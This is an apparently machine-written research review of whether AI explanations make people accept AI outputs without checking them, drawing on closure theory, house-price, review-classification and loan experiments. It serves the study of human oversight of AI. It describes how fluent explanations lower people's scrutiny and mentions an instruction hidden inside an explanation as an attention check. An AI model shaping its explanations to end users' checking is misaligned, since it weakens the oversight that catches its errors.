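# Do explanations of AI outputs stop people from checking and correcting them?

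## What cognitive closure is and how an explanation could bring it about

In an AI-assisted decision, a person makes the final choice after seeing an AI system's recommendation. For example, a radiologist might read a scan with the software's assessment beside it. This arrangement is worthwhile only if the person can sometimes tell a bad recommendation from a good one. Researchers use the term "overreliance" for accepting a wrong output. An override is a decision against the system in a single case, whereas correction is feedback intended to change how the system itself behaves.

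Many systems also give some explanation of their output, and the loan officer could see any of four main kinds. Feature highlighting marks the inputs that weighed most, such as existing debt counting towards refusal and a long employment record counting against it. A rule gives the condition that decided the case, such as "refuse if repayments would exceed 40 per cent of income". An explanation by example shows similar past applicants and what happened to their loans. A narrative explanation gives the reasons in ordinary prose, now usually written by a large language model.

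Designers add explanations because they expect people to judge an output better once they know the reason for it. If the system refused a loan over a debt that the applicant has since repaid, the loan officer can see the mistake and override the refusal. The opposite hypothesis is that a coherent reason makes the officer feel the matter is settled, so the officer stops checking. Checking here means any effort to find out whether the output is right, such as rereading the file, consulting a source or working the problem from scratch. The hypothesis takes its central idea from a social psychology theory that is about thirty years old.

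### The need for cognitive closure

Cognitive closure means having a firm answer and no longer looking for others. Kruglanski and Webster (1996), in *Motivated closing of the mind*, defined the need for it as a desire for definite knowledge on some issue. They treated this need as both a lasting trait that is stronger in some people than in others and a state that a situation can bring on in anyone.

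Arie Kruglanski, a psychologist at the University of Maryland, later set out the theory in his book *The Psychology of Closed Mindedness* (2004). He stresses that the need for closure is a desire for any firm answer, as opposed to confusion or ambiguity. An air traveller who wants to know the departure gate does not mind which gate it is. A mother who hopes to hear that her child did well in an exam wants a particular answer, which Kruglanski classes as a different motive. Similarly, an AI user who wants a particular answer will welcome outputs that supply it and dispute the rest, while a user who wants closure is likely to accept whatever the system offers.

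Kruglanski argues that thinking has no natural end, because a person could always gather one more fact. People still have to act, so the mind needs a way to end an inquiry. How strongly someone wants this closure depends on the benefits of having it and the drawbacks of lacking it. Time pressure raises the need because having an answer matters more when there is a deadline. Noise, fatigue, alcohol and dull tasks also raise it by making further thought laborious. The need falls when people must account for their decisions, fear a serious mistake, or enjoy the problem. Some people prefer to keep a question open, and some situations lead people to prefer this too. A loan officer with forty files to clear before lunch in a loud office is likely to want closure, and much AI-assisted work is done under similar conditions.

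People with a strong need for closure want an answer soon, so they "seize" on the first cue that promises one. They also want to keep that answer, so they "freeze" on it and give little weight to later information. Kruglanski adds that they come up with fewer rival explanations of the facts, which makes them surer of their judgment even though they searched less. He also holds that the process is unconscious, so people who stop early feel that they considered about the right amount. Asking users whether they checked an output carefully enough is therefore a poor way to test the hypothesis.

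A strong need for cognitive closure makes people easier to persuade if they have no opinion yet, and harder to persuade if they already have one. Kruglanski, Webster and Adena Klem tested this in 1993 with a mock jury. Each participant read the essentials of a civil suit between an airline and a lumber company, then discussed the verdict with a partner who was secretly working for the experimenters and always took the other side. Half the participants also received a legal analysis that favoured one party. To raise the need for closure, the experimenters ran a noisy computer printer in the room during some sessions. The noise made participants without the analysis easier to persuade and quicker to give up arguing, but it made those with the analysis harder to persuade. A repeat of the study, which measured need for closure as a trait by questionnaire instead of using the printer, produced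 the same pattern.

A shopping study looked more directly at the search for information. Vermeir, Van Kenhove and Hendrickx (2002), whose work Kruglanski summarises, had people choose repeatedly among brands of detergent or margarine in a simulated store. They treated a shopper's mind as made up once the shopper began using a decision rule, such as price, that the shopper then kept to until the last choice. Shoppers with a strong need for cognitive closure looked up more product information before that point than after it. Shoppers with a weak need showed no such difference, and fewer of them ever settled on a rule.

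Applied to AI, the theory predicts that a hurried user who has no view of the case will seize on the system's answer, while one who has already reached a diagnosis will freeze on it and resist the system even when the system is right. The theory therefore doesn't predict that people will generally accept what they see. The order in which a person sees the case and the recommendation should matter a great deal.

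A bare "refuse" is already a firm answer, but people may still need an explanation to reach closure. Kruglanski writes in his book that nobody knowingly adopts an answer they judge to be invalid, and that people cannot reach closure without some evidence in its favour, so they seize on such evidence wherever they find it. An explanation would supply that evidence. The legal analysis did something similar for the mock jurors by turning a hunch into an opinion that they then defended under noise. The parallel is loose, though, because the experimenters measured resistance to a partner's arguments, not failure to check a machine's output.

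### The feeling of understanding

Evidence settles a question only for someone who feels they have understood it, and people are poor judges of their own understanding. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil coined the term "illusion of explanatory depth" for people's belief that they understand how something works better than they do. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes the original procedure. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They rated their understanding of how 48 items work, including a zipper and a can opener. Next they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of the items, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's account. Then they rated themselves again.

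People rated their understanding higher before they tried to explain something than afterwards. A later estimate from two of the original studies puts the effect at about half a standard deviation. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of film plots, facts such as national capitals, or procedures such as cooking pasta. In *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, Keil (2010) made the more general point that lay understanding is coarse and full of gaps, and that most people overestimate it.

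Psychologists disagree about what causes this illusion of understanding. The traditional account is that people grasp roughly what kind of thing they are dealing with and mistake this for knowing how it works. Gaviria and Corredor tried to enlarge the illusion by making students hold patterns and syllables in memory while rating their understanding of historical events. The memory load had no direct effect, but in exploratory analyses the illusion was larger among students who did worse on the memory tasks and smaller among more analytical students.

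Rozenblit and Keil's participants overrated what they already knew. They had read no explanation when they gave their inflated ratings, and the ratings fell when they tried to produce one themselves. The hypothesis about AI also requires that reading someone else's explanation raises the feeling of understanding more than it raises understanding. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, an essay on how people misjudge their own knowledge, suggests that the illusion could grow when people believe a source has given a deep explanation but the explanation is shallow. For AI this is a conjecture, and testing it requires an experiment in which some people see explanations and others do not.

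In *The seductions of clarity*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that a sense of clarity ends the search for evidence. People have limited attention and far more open questions than they can pursue, so they need some rough sign that they have thought enough about a matter for now. Nguyen proposes that the sense of clarity is one such sign. People keep thinking while they are confused, and move on to something more pressing once the matter feels clear. The sign is useful because it is quick, but its quickness also means it can be wrong, since people can feel that a matter is clear long before they have examined it thoroughly.

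According to Nguyen, a person who genuinely understands something can easily sort new cases, see connections, produce explanations on demand and pass them on to others. Anything that gives people the sensation of doing these things will feel like understanding, whether or not it is accurate. A maker who does not care about accuracy has an advantage, because they can design the product for the sensation alone. Nguyen's examples are conspiracy theories and bureaucratic metrics such as grade averages and citation counts, and he does not discuss AI. He points out that a system people built for good administrative reasons can have the same effect without any manipulator. The same could be true of an explanation that a designer made readable to help the user.

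He also notes that ending an inquiry too early is most dangerous in areas like morals and social policy, where there may be no obvious failure to correct the mistake. When a theory of bridge-building is bad, bridges fall. Many AI-assisted decisions are more like the moral and policy cases. For example, a loan officer who wrongly refuses an applicant never learns whether the applicant would have repaid the loan.

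The evidence for the argument is indirect. Nguyen cites experiments in which people more readily believed statements that were familiar or printed in a legible typeface. He concedes that this ease of reading might seem too minor to end an important inquiry, and bases his argument on the fuller feeling of understanding. He calls the central idea a supposition and says it needs more empirical work.

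Nguyen's account and Kruglanski's overlap but differ. For Kruglanski, a person stops because they want an answer, so the effect should be strong in people with a high need for cognitive closure and weak or reversed in people who like to keep questions open. Nguyen describes a shortcut that anyone with limited time may sensibly use, however much they want an answer. If explanations reduced checking equally in both groups, that would be evidence against Kruglanski's version of the hypothesis but not against Nguyen's.

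### The chain from explanation to missed error

Together, these ideas imply that reading an explanation gives users a sense of understanding, which ends their search for further evidence. Users then override and correct the AI less often, because they seldom find anything to object to once they have stopped looking.

Any of these steps can fail. People may never read the explanation, or may read it and stay puzzled. They may feel that they understand and still check because their job requires it. Fewer overrides may even be an improvement, if the ones that disappear were mistakes. Beyond checking, correcting the system requires the user to notice an error and think it worth the trouble of reporting to the system.

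*Cognitive Agency Surrender* (Xu, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a perspective article that proposes a theory and a research agenda, gives the fullest recent statement of the chain. In this account, a highly coherent rationale immediately satisfies the user, which brings on the freezing that Kruglanski and Webster described. The user stops reasoning analytically and makes no further attempt to verify. Explanations would therefore strengthen the bias that designers hoped they would correct. The article proposes a remedy called "scaffolded cognitive friction", in which several AI agents openly disagree and the user has to decide between them.

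The article contains no experiment on users. Its only data come from a language classifier that Xu and colleagues ran over 1,223 papers on human–computer interaction from 2023 to early March 2026. The classifier put 67.3 per cent of the 2026 papers in a category that favours effortless, "frictionless" use and 13.1 per cent in a category that defends human judgment, down from 19.1 per cent in 2025. These figures describe what researchers write about and don't measure whether anybody stopped checking after reading an explanation. Xu and colleagues propose that later studies track mental effort with measures such as eye movements, pupil size and blood flow in the brain, and test whether disagreement among agents would shrink the illusion of explanatory depth.

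Its theory also departs from its sources in two places. First, Xu and colleagues describe the wish to remove ambiguity as a drive intrinsic to humans, while Kruglanski's theory is about how much that wish varies. Second, they place the harm of fluent AI before the user reads the answer. They propose to analyse choices with a drift diffusion model, which treats deciding as the gradual build-up of noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold for one option or the other. They argue that fluent AI shifts the starting point, so that users accustomed to fluent answers come to each new one already close to "accept". That is trust the user has before reading anything. Closure produced by a coherent reason would have to come after the reading, and would look more like a lower threshold, with less evidence needed before the person stops.

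### Four other ways to the same result

Trust is the most obvious alternative to closure. A system that gives reasons looks competent, and a user may accept its answer without following the reasons. If so, the content of the explanation hardly matters, and acceptance should also rise for outputs that come without one. Kruglanski's theory allows for this. He writes that wanting to be right can make people accept an answer sooner when its source seems beyond doubt, so even a careful user may stop checking early. To tell trust from closure, an experimenter could compare a coherent explanation with a muddled one of the same length. Both should raise acceptance if users respond to the mere presence of reasons, but the muddled one should leave users uneasy and still looking if closure is the cause.

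Information overload would make users miss errors for a different reason, because reading the explanation takes attention away from the case. Users should then take longer, at least until they give up. Overload is hard to separate from closure when an explanation is long and tangled, because Kruglanski expects laborious processing to raise the need for cognitive closure, and such an explanation might raise that need without satisfying it. The two accounts make opposite predictions about short, clear explanations, which should be the safest kind if overload causes the missed errors and the most dangerous if closure does.

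Another account, which experiments with mazes have tested, is that people weigh the effort of checking an output against the consequences of a mistake. On this account, an explanation matters only if it changes that effort. A highlighted line that lets the loan officer confirm a debt in seconds should lead to more checking and fewer accepted errors, while an explanation that takes as much work to verify as the original file should change nothing. Raising the stakes would not distinguish this account from cognitive closure, because fear of a serious error also lowers the need for closure. Making the check easier is a better test, because a person who feels that the question is settled has no reason to do even an easy check.

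Finally, the explanation may be good evidence. If sound reasons accompany right outputs more often than wrong ones, a user who reads them will accept more of the right outputs and fewer of the wrong ones. Such a user might well spend less time and check less without being worse off. Nguyen, who warns against clarity, cites a calculation by Rolf Reber and Christian Unkelbach that ease of processing is a good guide to truth when true statements outnumber false ones, and a better guide the larger the majority. If an AI system is usually right, ease may therefore serve the user well most of the time.

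| Account | Time spent | Checking | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closure | Falls once the explanation makes sense | Falls, even where a check is cheap | Rises for right and wrong outputs, most with coherent explanations |
| Greater trust | Falls, with little of it spent on the explanation | Falls, also for outputs without an explanation | Rises for right and wrong outputs, whatever the explanation contains |
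| Information overload | Rises until the user gives up | Falls as explanations grow longer | More wrong outputs slip through, and some right ones may be lost |
| Cost of checking | Depends on the effort a check takes | Rises if the explanation makes a check easier, otherwise stays the same | Falls for wrong outputs if checks get easier, otherwise stays the same |
| Good evidence | May fall | May fall without harm | Rises for right outputs, falls for wrong ones |

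### A worked example

Overall accuracy is the easiest figure to report, but it can hide all of these differences. Suppose an AI system makes 100 recommendations in cases with two possible answers, and 80 of them are right. A user who rejects a wrong recommendation therefore ends up with the right answer.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted (of 80) | 72 | 78 |
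| Wrong outputs accepted (of 20) | 10 | 16 |
| Errors caught | 10 | 4 |
| Correct final decisions | 82 | 82 |

The user gets six more decisions right by no longer rejecting good advice, and six more wrong by no longer catching bad advice. These changes cancel out, so the last row shows no effect from the explanations, even though the user now catches 4 errors instead of 10. If accepting a wrong output does three times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the total harm rises from 38 units to 50. If rejecting a right output does three times as much harm as accepting a wrong one, it falls from 34 to 22.

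Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, separates two things that acceptance figures mix together. One is sensitivity, written d′, or how well the user tells right outputs from wrong ones. The other is the criterion, written c, or how ready the user is to accept at all. Let H be the share of right outputs that the user accepts and F the share of wrong outputs that the user accepts. The function z converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is about 1.28. Then

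$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)].$$

Without explanations, H is 0.90 and F is 0.50, which gives a d′ of 1.28 and a criterion of −0.64. With explanations, H is 0.975 and F is 0.80, which gives a d′ of 1.12 and a criterion of −1.40. A negative criterion means a bias towards acceptance, so this bias more than doubles with explanations, while sensitivity (d′) falls slightly.

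Changing the criterion and sensitivity one at a time shows how much each contributes. If only the criterion had moved, the user would have accepted about 78 right outputs and between 15 and 16 wrong ones, which is almost the whole effect. If only sensitivity had moved, the number of wrong outputs accepted would have risen from 10 to just under 11. The drop in d′ is also less robust than the shift in the criterion. If the user had accepted 77 right outputs with explanations instead of 78, d′ would have been 0.94, while the criterion would still have been −1.31.

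A shift towards acceptance can be reasonable. When a system is right 80 per cent of the time and both kinds of mistake cost the same, the best criterion for a user with a d′ of 1.28 is about −1.08. The user without explanations was therefore too reluctant to accept outputs, and the user with explanations is somewhat too ready to accept them. Even with the best criterion, this user would get only about 83 per cent of decisions right, so overall accuracy changes little even when the number of errors caught changes a great deal.

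The example is evidence against some of the rival accounts. Explanations that gave good evidence about each output, or made checking easier, should have raised d′, and overload should have lowered it by more than this. Closure and trust both fit the example, in which the user tells right outputs from wrong ones about as well as before but accepts more of both. To distinguish closure from trust, an experimenter has to find out whether, before deciding, people read the explanation, feel that they understand, and then stop looking.

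## The house-price experiments: a transparent model whose mistakes went unnoticed

Much of the worry that explanations hide an AI system's errors goes back to a study of New York apartment prices. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018; final version 2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues at Microsoft Research tested whether people use a model better when they can see how it works. They ran four experiments with 3,800 online participants in total. The explanation was a formula on the screen rather than written reasons.

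The researchers pre-registered every experiment, recording their hypotheses before they collected the data. This matters because the result that made the study famous was the opposite of what they had expected.

### The task

Participants estimated what apartments on Manhattan's Upper West Side had sold for. The screen listed eight facts about each apartment, including its floor area, bedrooms, bathrooms and distance from the subway, and then showed a model's predicted price. The model was a linear regression, which multiplies each fact by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Its simpler version used only two facts. In dollars,

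$$\text{price} = 350{,}000 \times \text{bathrooms} + 1{,}000 \times \text{square feet} - 260{,}000.$$

The researchers randomly gave some participants this version and others a version that used all eight facts. In each group, some people saw the formula and others saw only the predicted price (a "black box"). Another group had no model. Both versions gave the same rounded price for every apartment but one, and everyone saw all eight facts, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the screen presented the model.

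The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about 250 in each group. They practised on ten apartments and learned the real price after each. Then they worked through twelve new ones without feedback. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, rated their confidence in it and gave their own estimate.

The last two apartments exposed a weakness in the formula, which adds $350,000 for every bathroom however small the apartment is. One was a real one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms. The researchers invented the other, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The formula prices the invented apartment at about $1.5 million. There is no sale price to compare this with, but the researchers were confident that it was far too high.

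### The results

| What participants saw | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Distance from the model, typical apartments | Error against the real price, typical apartments | Estimate for the three-bathroom apartment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula, two facts | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 | $1.48 million |
| Formula, eight facts | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 | $1.38 million |
| Black box, two facts | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 | $1.36 million |
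| Black box, eight facts | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 | $1.25 million |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 | – |

The short formula did help people predict what the model would say. Their guesses missed by $132,000 on average, compared with more than $200,000 in every other group. The people who saw the eight-fact formula made the worst guesses.

Understanding the model better did not lead people to follow it more closely. On the ten typical apartments, people's estimates differed from the model's price by about the same amount whether they saw the short formula or the eight-fact black box. Most would have done better to copy the model, because its errors were smaller than theirs. People with any model still made much better estimates than people without one.

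The researchers had expected the formula to help people notice a large mistake, although they pre-registered only that the groups would differ. Instead, people who saw the formula stayed closer to the inflated price of the three-bathroom apartment than people with a black box did (p = 0.003). The evidence was more mixed for the real two-bathroom apartment. Seeing the formula did not bring people significantly closer to the model's price, but their estimates were further from the actual price. People with no model estimated that price more accurately than people with one.

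Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 750 new participants, dividing all prices by ten in case New York prices had confused people. This time they predicted in advance that the formula would make mistakes harder to notice, and it did for the three-bathroom apartment, which the model priced at about $150,000. People who saw a formula estimated $146,000 (two facts) and $136,000 (eight) on average, while those with a black box estimated $132,000 and $122,000.

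### Information overload

A third experiment, with 1,000 participants, gave the researchers their clue. Its main purpose was to check the finding on following the model with a different measure, called weight of advice. If a person first estimates $u_1$, sees the model's prediction $m$ and then settles on $u_2$, then

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|u_2 - u_1|}{|m - u_1|}.$$

Someone who first estimates $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and revises to $1.2 million has moved halfway to the prediction, which is a weight of advice of 0.5. This measure confirmed that people gave the transparent two-fact model no more weight than the eight-fact black box. To calculate it, the researchers had to collect people's estimates for all twelve apartments before mentioning the model. With this change, people who saw a formula were no worse at noticing the overpriced apartments than people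 with a black box.

The researchers proposed two reasons. One was information overload from the crowded display. Pricing the apartment first makes people look at its bathrooms, which they may not do if they see the apartment and the formula together. The other was anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number already in view. In the first two experiments, people could see their own guess of the model's prediction when they gave their final estimate, and those who knew the short formula had guessed high.

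The last experiment, with 800 participants, removed the guessing step and used only the two-fact model. For the unusual apartments, half the participants saw a message that pointed out the odd combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asked them to take it into account. A second invented apartment had three bathrooms in 350 square feet, and the formula prices it at about $1.1 million.

| Average estimate | Formula shown | Black box |
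|---|---|---|
| 726 square feet, no message | $1.43 million | $1.32 million |
| 726 square feet, message | $1.27 million | $1.27 million |
| 350 square feet, no message | $1.03 million | $0.92 million |
| 350 square feet, message | $0.89 million | $0.84 million |

Without the message, people who saw the formula again stayed closer to the model's mistaken prediction than people who saw the black box, so anchoring on one's own guess cannot fully explain the effect. With the message, the difference between the two groups was no longer statistically significant for either apartment.

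### Overload or closure?

Cognitive closure could also explain the missed mistake. The two-fact formula is easy to follow, and a person who sees where a price comes from may feel no need to look at the apartment again. Looking again would have taken almost no effort, since the bathrooms were listed on the same screen.

The message's effect doesn't show whether people were overloaded or had reached closure. The message directed attention to the facts, which would help with overload, but it also made clear that the question was still open, and that could have prompted people who had reached closure to reconsider. It even lowered the estimates of people with a black box, who had no formula to distract them. Asking people for their own estimates in advance is just as ambiguous, because it makes them look at the apartment but also gives them an answer to freeze on.

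Comparing the short and long formulas is a better test, because the short one should do more harm only if closure is the cause. Both did about the same harm. Seeing a formula raised the average estimate for the three-bathroom apartment by about $120,000 with two facts and $130,000 with eight, and by about $14,000 in both cases when prices were a tenth as high. The researchers argue for overload by pointing out that people who saw the eight-fact formula did worst on the typical apartments. But the gap in accuracy there was at most about 1 per cent of the average price in the first experiment, and this group's estimates for the three-bathroom apartment were further from the model's mistaken estimate than those of people who saw the short formula.

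The results for typical apartments are evidence against closure. If seeing the formula had settled the question for people, they should have moved closer to the model on every apartment, but they did not. Overload predicts no difference on typical apartments, because they have nothing odd to overlook. In the first experiment, people who saw the short formula were slightly more confident in the model's predictions, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but this did not recur in the second.

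People may also have missed the model's mistakes because they had adopted the short formula as their own method. In a small trial run, people who had been using it gave estimates closer to the model's for new apartments, even before they saw its prediction. They had apparently learned to value a bathroom at $350,000. Someone who had learned this would overprice a three-bathroom apartment even if they weren't overwhelmed and didn't feel that the matter was closed.

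The researchers say in the 2021 version that they took no process measures, such as having people think aloud, so they cannot tell whether participants missed the extra bathrooms or saw them and thought they were worth the money. Overload fits the results somewhat better than closure does, mainly because of the typical apartments, but the experiments were not designed to compare the two.

### Accepting right and wrong advice alike

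People estimating a house price can move part of the way towards a model's prediction, so there is no clear line between accepting and rejecting it. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, studied tasks in which the answer is either right or wrong. They had noticed that the AI was much more accurate than the people in earlier studies that credited explanations with better decisions, so people could improve just by agreeing with it. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51 per cent of the time, people with the AI about 75 per cent, and the AI alone 87 per cent.

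Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as an unaided person. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers to judge whether beer reviews were positive, do the same for book reviews, or answer logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). About 100 people in each condition completed each task. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and its confidence, and most also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words or sentences that supported the AI's answer. For the LSAT, it was a short argument that one of the researchers wrote or adapted from a preparation book. On the review tasks the AI was right 84 per cent of the time and the large bonuses began above 90 per cent, so workers could not earn them by agreeing every time.

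In all three tasks, people helped by the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but explanations did not significantly improve their accuracy further. On the beer reviews, accuracy was 89 per cent when people saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88 per cent when they also saw an explanation. Explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right, but on the beer reviews and the LSAT they made people less accurate when it was wrong. The researchers concluded that explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct.

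This summary leaves out the book reviews, which were an exception. Explaining the AI's answer improved people's accuracy by 5 per cent on the reviews it got wrong, compared with showing its confidence alone. Most of those mistakes were easy for people to spot, and participants learned after every review whether they had been right. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people saw the AI fail at obvious cases and stopped relying on it. In a sample of written comments, 30 per cent of participants in the book-review task said they had mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11 per cent on the LSAT.

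Some of these comments describe people using an explanation to read less. Of those who mentioned the explanations, 27 per cent on the beer reviews and 32 per cent on the book reviews said the highlights helped them get through the text faster. Only 17 per cent on the review tasks, and 2 per cent on the LSAT, said they used explanations to check the AI's answer. These are self-reports from small samples. Reading faster is not always a mistake, but it is closer to what the closure hypothesis describes than anything in the house-price study.

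The researchers also tried giving reasons for the AI's second choice when its confidence was low. The closure account predicts that an opposing argument will keep the question open, while the overload account predicts that extra material will make things worse. People who saw both sides agreed with the AI less often in these cases, which fits the closure account. But their overall accuracy did not improve significantly, perhaps because a person who doubts the AI still has to find the right answer.

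### What later reviews add

Neither study involved an AI system that writes its own explanations, and both used crowd workers on short tasks. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* is still good evidence that a visible formula can make a mistake harder to notice, since the effect appeared in three of its four experiments, each with new participants. The later reviews mostly measure accuracy, so they are more relevant to Bansal and colleagues' other finding, that explanations did not significantly improve accuracy.

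In the largest of them, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone examined experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 to find when a person and an AI together do better than either alone. According to MIT Sloan, the business school where Malone works, the combination did significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone, across 370 results from 106 experiments. Bansal and colleagues' success on all three tasks was therefore unusual, and probably owed something to their choice of questions.

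Haag (2025), in *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance*, pooled studies of AI explanations. People did better with an AI that explained itself, but Haag concluded that the explanations were not the main reason. The type of explanation made little difference. The journal version, Haag (2026), compares explainable AI support with unaided decisions across 4,589 participants and finds larger gains in studies with a higher risk of bias. This comparison can't isolate the effect of the explanations, because it also includes the benefit of the AI's answers.

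None of these averages shows whether explanations make people miss more errors. *AI-enhanced Collective Intelligence* (2024) reviews how people and AI work in groups. It cites studies in which explanations made people accept advice more often, whether or not it was correct, and one in which explanations reduced overreliance.

Feedback may partly explain why some studies had better results than others. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected. Explanations alone did not help people working with AI outperform both people alone and AI alone, but the few studies that gave participants feedback on their performance tended to show this benefit, especially when they also gave explanations. Bansal and colleagues gave feedback after every answer. In the house-price study, participants learned the real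 prices only during practice, on apartments with ordinary layouts, so they had no chance to find out that the formula overvalued bathrooms.

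## Whether people read explanations or avoid them

The house-price study did not establish whether people had noticed the third bathroom. It is similarly unclear whether people read explanations, and an explanation's content can end their search only if they do. If an unread explanation still leads people to accept an output, they must be taking its presence as a sign that the system is competent, as the trust account holds. People who choose not to look at an explanation have made up their minds about the output before seeing any reasons for it.

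### A few seconds per explanation

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) set out to test how the format of an explanation affects trust. They had assumed that participants would read the explanations, but the data showed that many had not, so they dropped their original questions and looked at who had paid attention and when. This analysis is exploratory, and the patterns it found still need to be confirmed in a new experiment.

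Each of 283 online participants predicted whether 15 university students in Portugal would graduate or drop out. The stated aim was to direct extra support to students who needed it. For each student, participants saw a table of grades, credits, family background and debts, and gave a first answer. Then they saw the AI's prediction and gave a final answer. They never found out which answers were correct. The AI was right about 11 of the 15 students, somewhat better than the participants did alone.

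One group saw only the prediction. The others also saw how strongly each fact had counted for or against graduation, shown as red and green highlights in the table, a bar chart, or prose ChatGPT wrote from the same figures. The paper's sample text is about 270 words long, which takes most adults more than a minute to read. It includes the claim that being male slightly lowers the student's chances, the kind of reason a human overseer is supposed to notice.

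The researchers measured attention by the time between the appearance of the AI's prediction and the final answer. The median was 5.9 seconds, and in 44.8 per cent of cases people took less than five seconds. This is a rough measure because it includes time spent thinking and clicking. Such timings can also vary widely between samples. In the main sample of *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), adding explanations to a page raised the median time by 6.4 per cent, but in a second sample with the same instrument and platform the increase was between 80 and 158 per cent, depending on the scenario.

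In their second round of data collection, Spillner and colleagues also hid an instruction to pick the wrong answer inside one of the explanations. Of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87 per cent missed it. The researchers concede that they hid it too well. It also appeared in the easiest case, where everyone's first answer already matched the AI's prediction. The test is therefore good evidence that people skip explanations for things they already believe, but it doesn't show much about how they read when the AI contradicts them.

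People seem to look longer when the AI disagrees with them. When it agreed with their first answer, participants spent 54 per cent as long on the final one as when it disagreed. They also spent longer on the final answer if the first had taken them longer, perhaps because they were less sure of the first. Participants took 1.9 times as long with highlights as with the bare prediction, 3.2 times as long with bar charts and 4.0 times as long with text, though much of that difference probably reflects how long each format takes to read. Neither experience with AI nor self-rated knowledge of the subject predicted the time people spent.

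Final answers given in under two seconds were right 75 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for those that took more than twenty seconds. People may have spent longer on the harder cases.

### Who changed their minds

When the AI disagreed with participants' first answer, they switched to the AI's answer 42.9 per cent of the time. They switched more often when the AI was right, but the text explanations affected people with and without experience of AI very differently.

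| Cases in which the AI disagreed | Switched when the AI was right | Switched when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | 48% | 34% |
| Text explanation, experience with AI | 51.1% | 36.9% |
| Text explanation, no experience with AI | 76.7% | 73.3% |

These rates give a d′, the sensitivity measure from the worked example, of about 0.36 for the first two rows and 0.11 for the last. The inexperienced participants who were shown a page of reasons, which they may not have read, deferred to the AI about three-quarters of the time and could hardly tell good advice from bad. Closure and trust both predict this shift towards acceptance.

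The result is hard to attribute to the mere presence of a reason, because highlights did not significantly raise switching. In the researchers' statistical model, the odds of switching were 6.5 times as high with text as with no explanation and 4.9 times as high with a bar chart, although both estimates are very imprecise. But a long text may look more competent than a few coloured cells even to someone who skims it. Another weakness of the comparison is that the bare predictions and highlights came from a first round in which the researchers scripted the AI's answers, while the charts and texts came from a later round with a real AI model that they had deliberately weakened.

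To test whether people respond to an explanation's content or only to its presence, researchers need an explanation with no content. Psychologists call this a placebic explanation, after experiments by Ellen Langer and colleagues on the excuses people will accept. According to *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), those experiments found that people notice when a reason is missing but may be satisfied with an empty one, and that they examine a reason's content only when prompted. Disagreement with the AI could be such a prompt, which would fit the longer times in the student experiment.

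However, showing people an explanation doesn't always make them more likely to accept a recommendation. *Less or More* (2025) tested explanations of a language model's recommendations on very small devices. Unstructured reasons slowed people down the most but didn't increase acceptance compared with giving no reasons. Acceptance was highest with structured reasons that stayed on the screen, which also took less time than unstructured ones. The study recorded what people accepted, but this doesn't show whether they accepted more mistakes.

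In the student data, the longer people had spent on their first answer, the less likely they were to give it up. This fits Kruglanski's theory better than any result about the explanations does. People seem to have frozen on their own conclusions, as the mock jurors did. Studies that ask for an answer before showing the AI's prediction may therefore understate how much explanations sway people who have no view yet.

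### Loan officers who chose not to know

Participants in the student experiment could ignore an explanation on their screen. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Alex Chan (2026), an economist at Harvard Business School, asked people whether they wanted to see one. Online participants acted as loan officers for a private US lender that was issuing real $10,000 loans. Rand (2026), in *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough*, reports that the study had 2,512 participants and that the borrowers were unemployed people who needed money for living expenses. Participants saw pairs of borrowers with details such as income, race, gender and family size. The AI put one borrower's chance of default below 10 per cent and the other's above 90 per cent. Participants could follow the AI and fund only the low-risk borrower, or override it and approve both loans.

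In the plan registered before data collection for *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (Chan, 2025), some participants always saw an explanation, some never did, and the rest could choose. Some of those with a choice received a hint that the AI might use financial factors, and others received a hint that it might use demographic ones. The explanation had three versions. The first described in general terms how a neural network predicts risk, the second added how much each financial fact had contributed to the high-risk rating, and the third also added the contributions of race and gender. A control group saw borrowers who differed in whether their phone number was odd or even, with race and gender removed.

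Participants' pay also varied. Some received a fixed bonus of $0.50, while others were offered a $1.00 bonus that depended on repayment, according to *Preference for explainable AI*, a summary of the paper by the online research library Altiorem. The second group had a reason to follow the AI even if it was discriminating.

About 80 per cent of participants chose to see the risk scores, but only about 45 per cent chose to see an explanation, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*. The repayment bonus made people more likely to ask for the prediction and, by Altiorem's figures, 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation. This gap was about 10 points in a condition that drew attention to auditing the AI for fairness. It almost disappeared when arbitrary details replaced the demographic ones, and it faded when Chan framed the explanation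 as purely financial.

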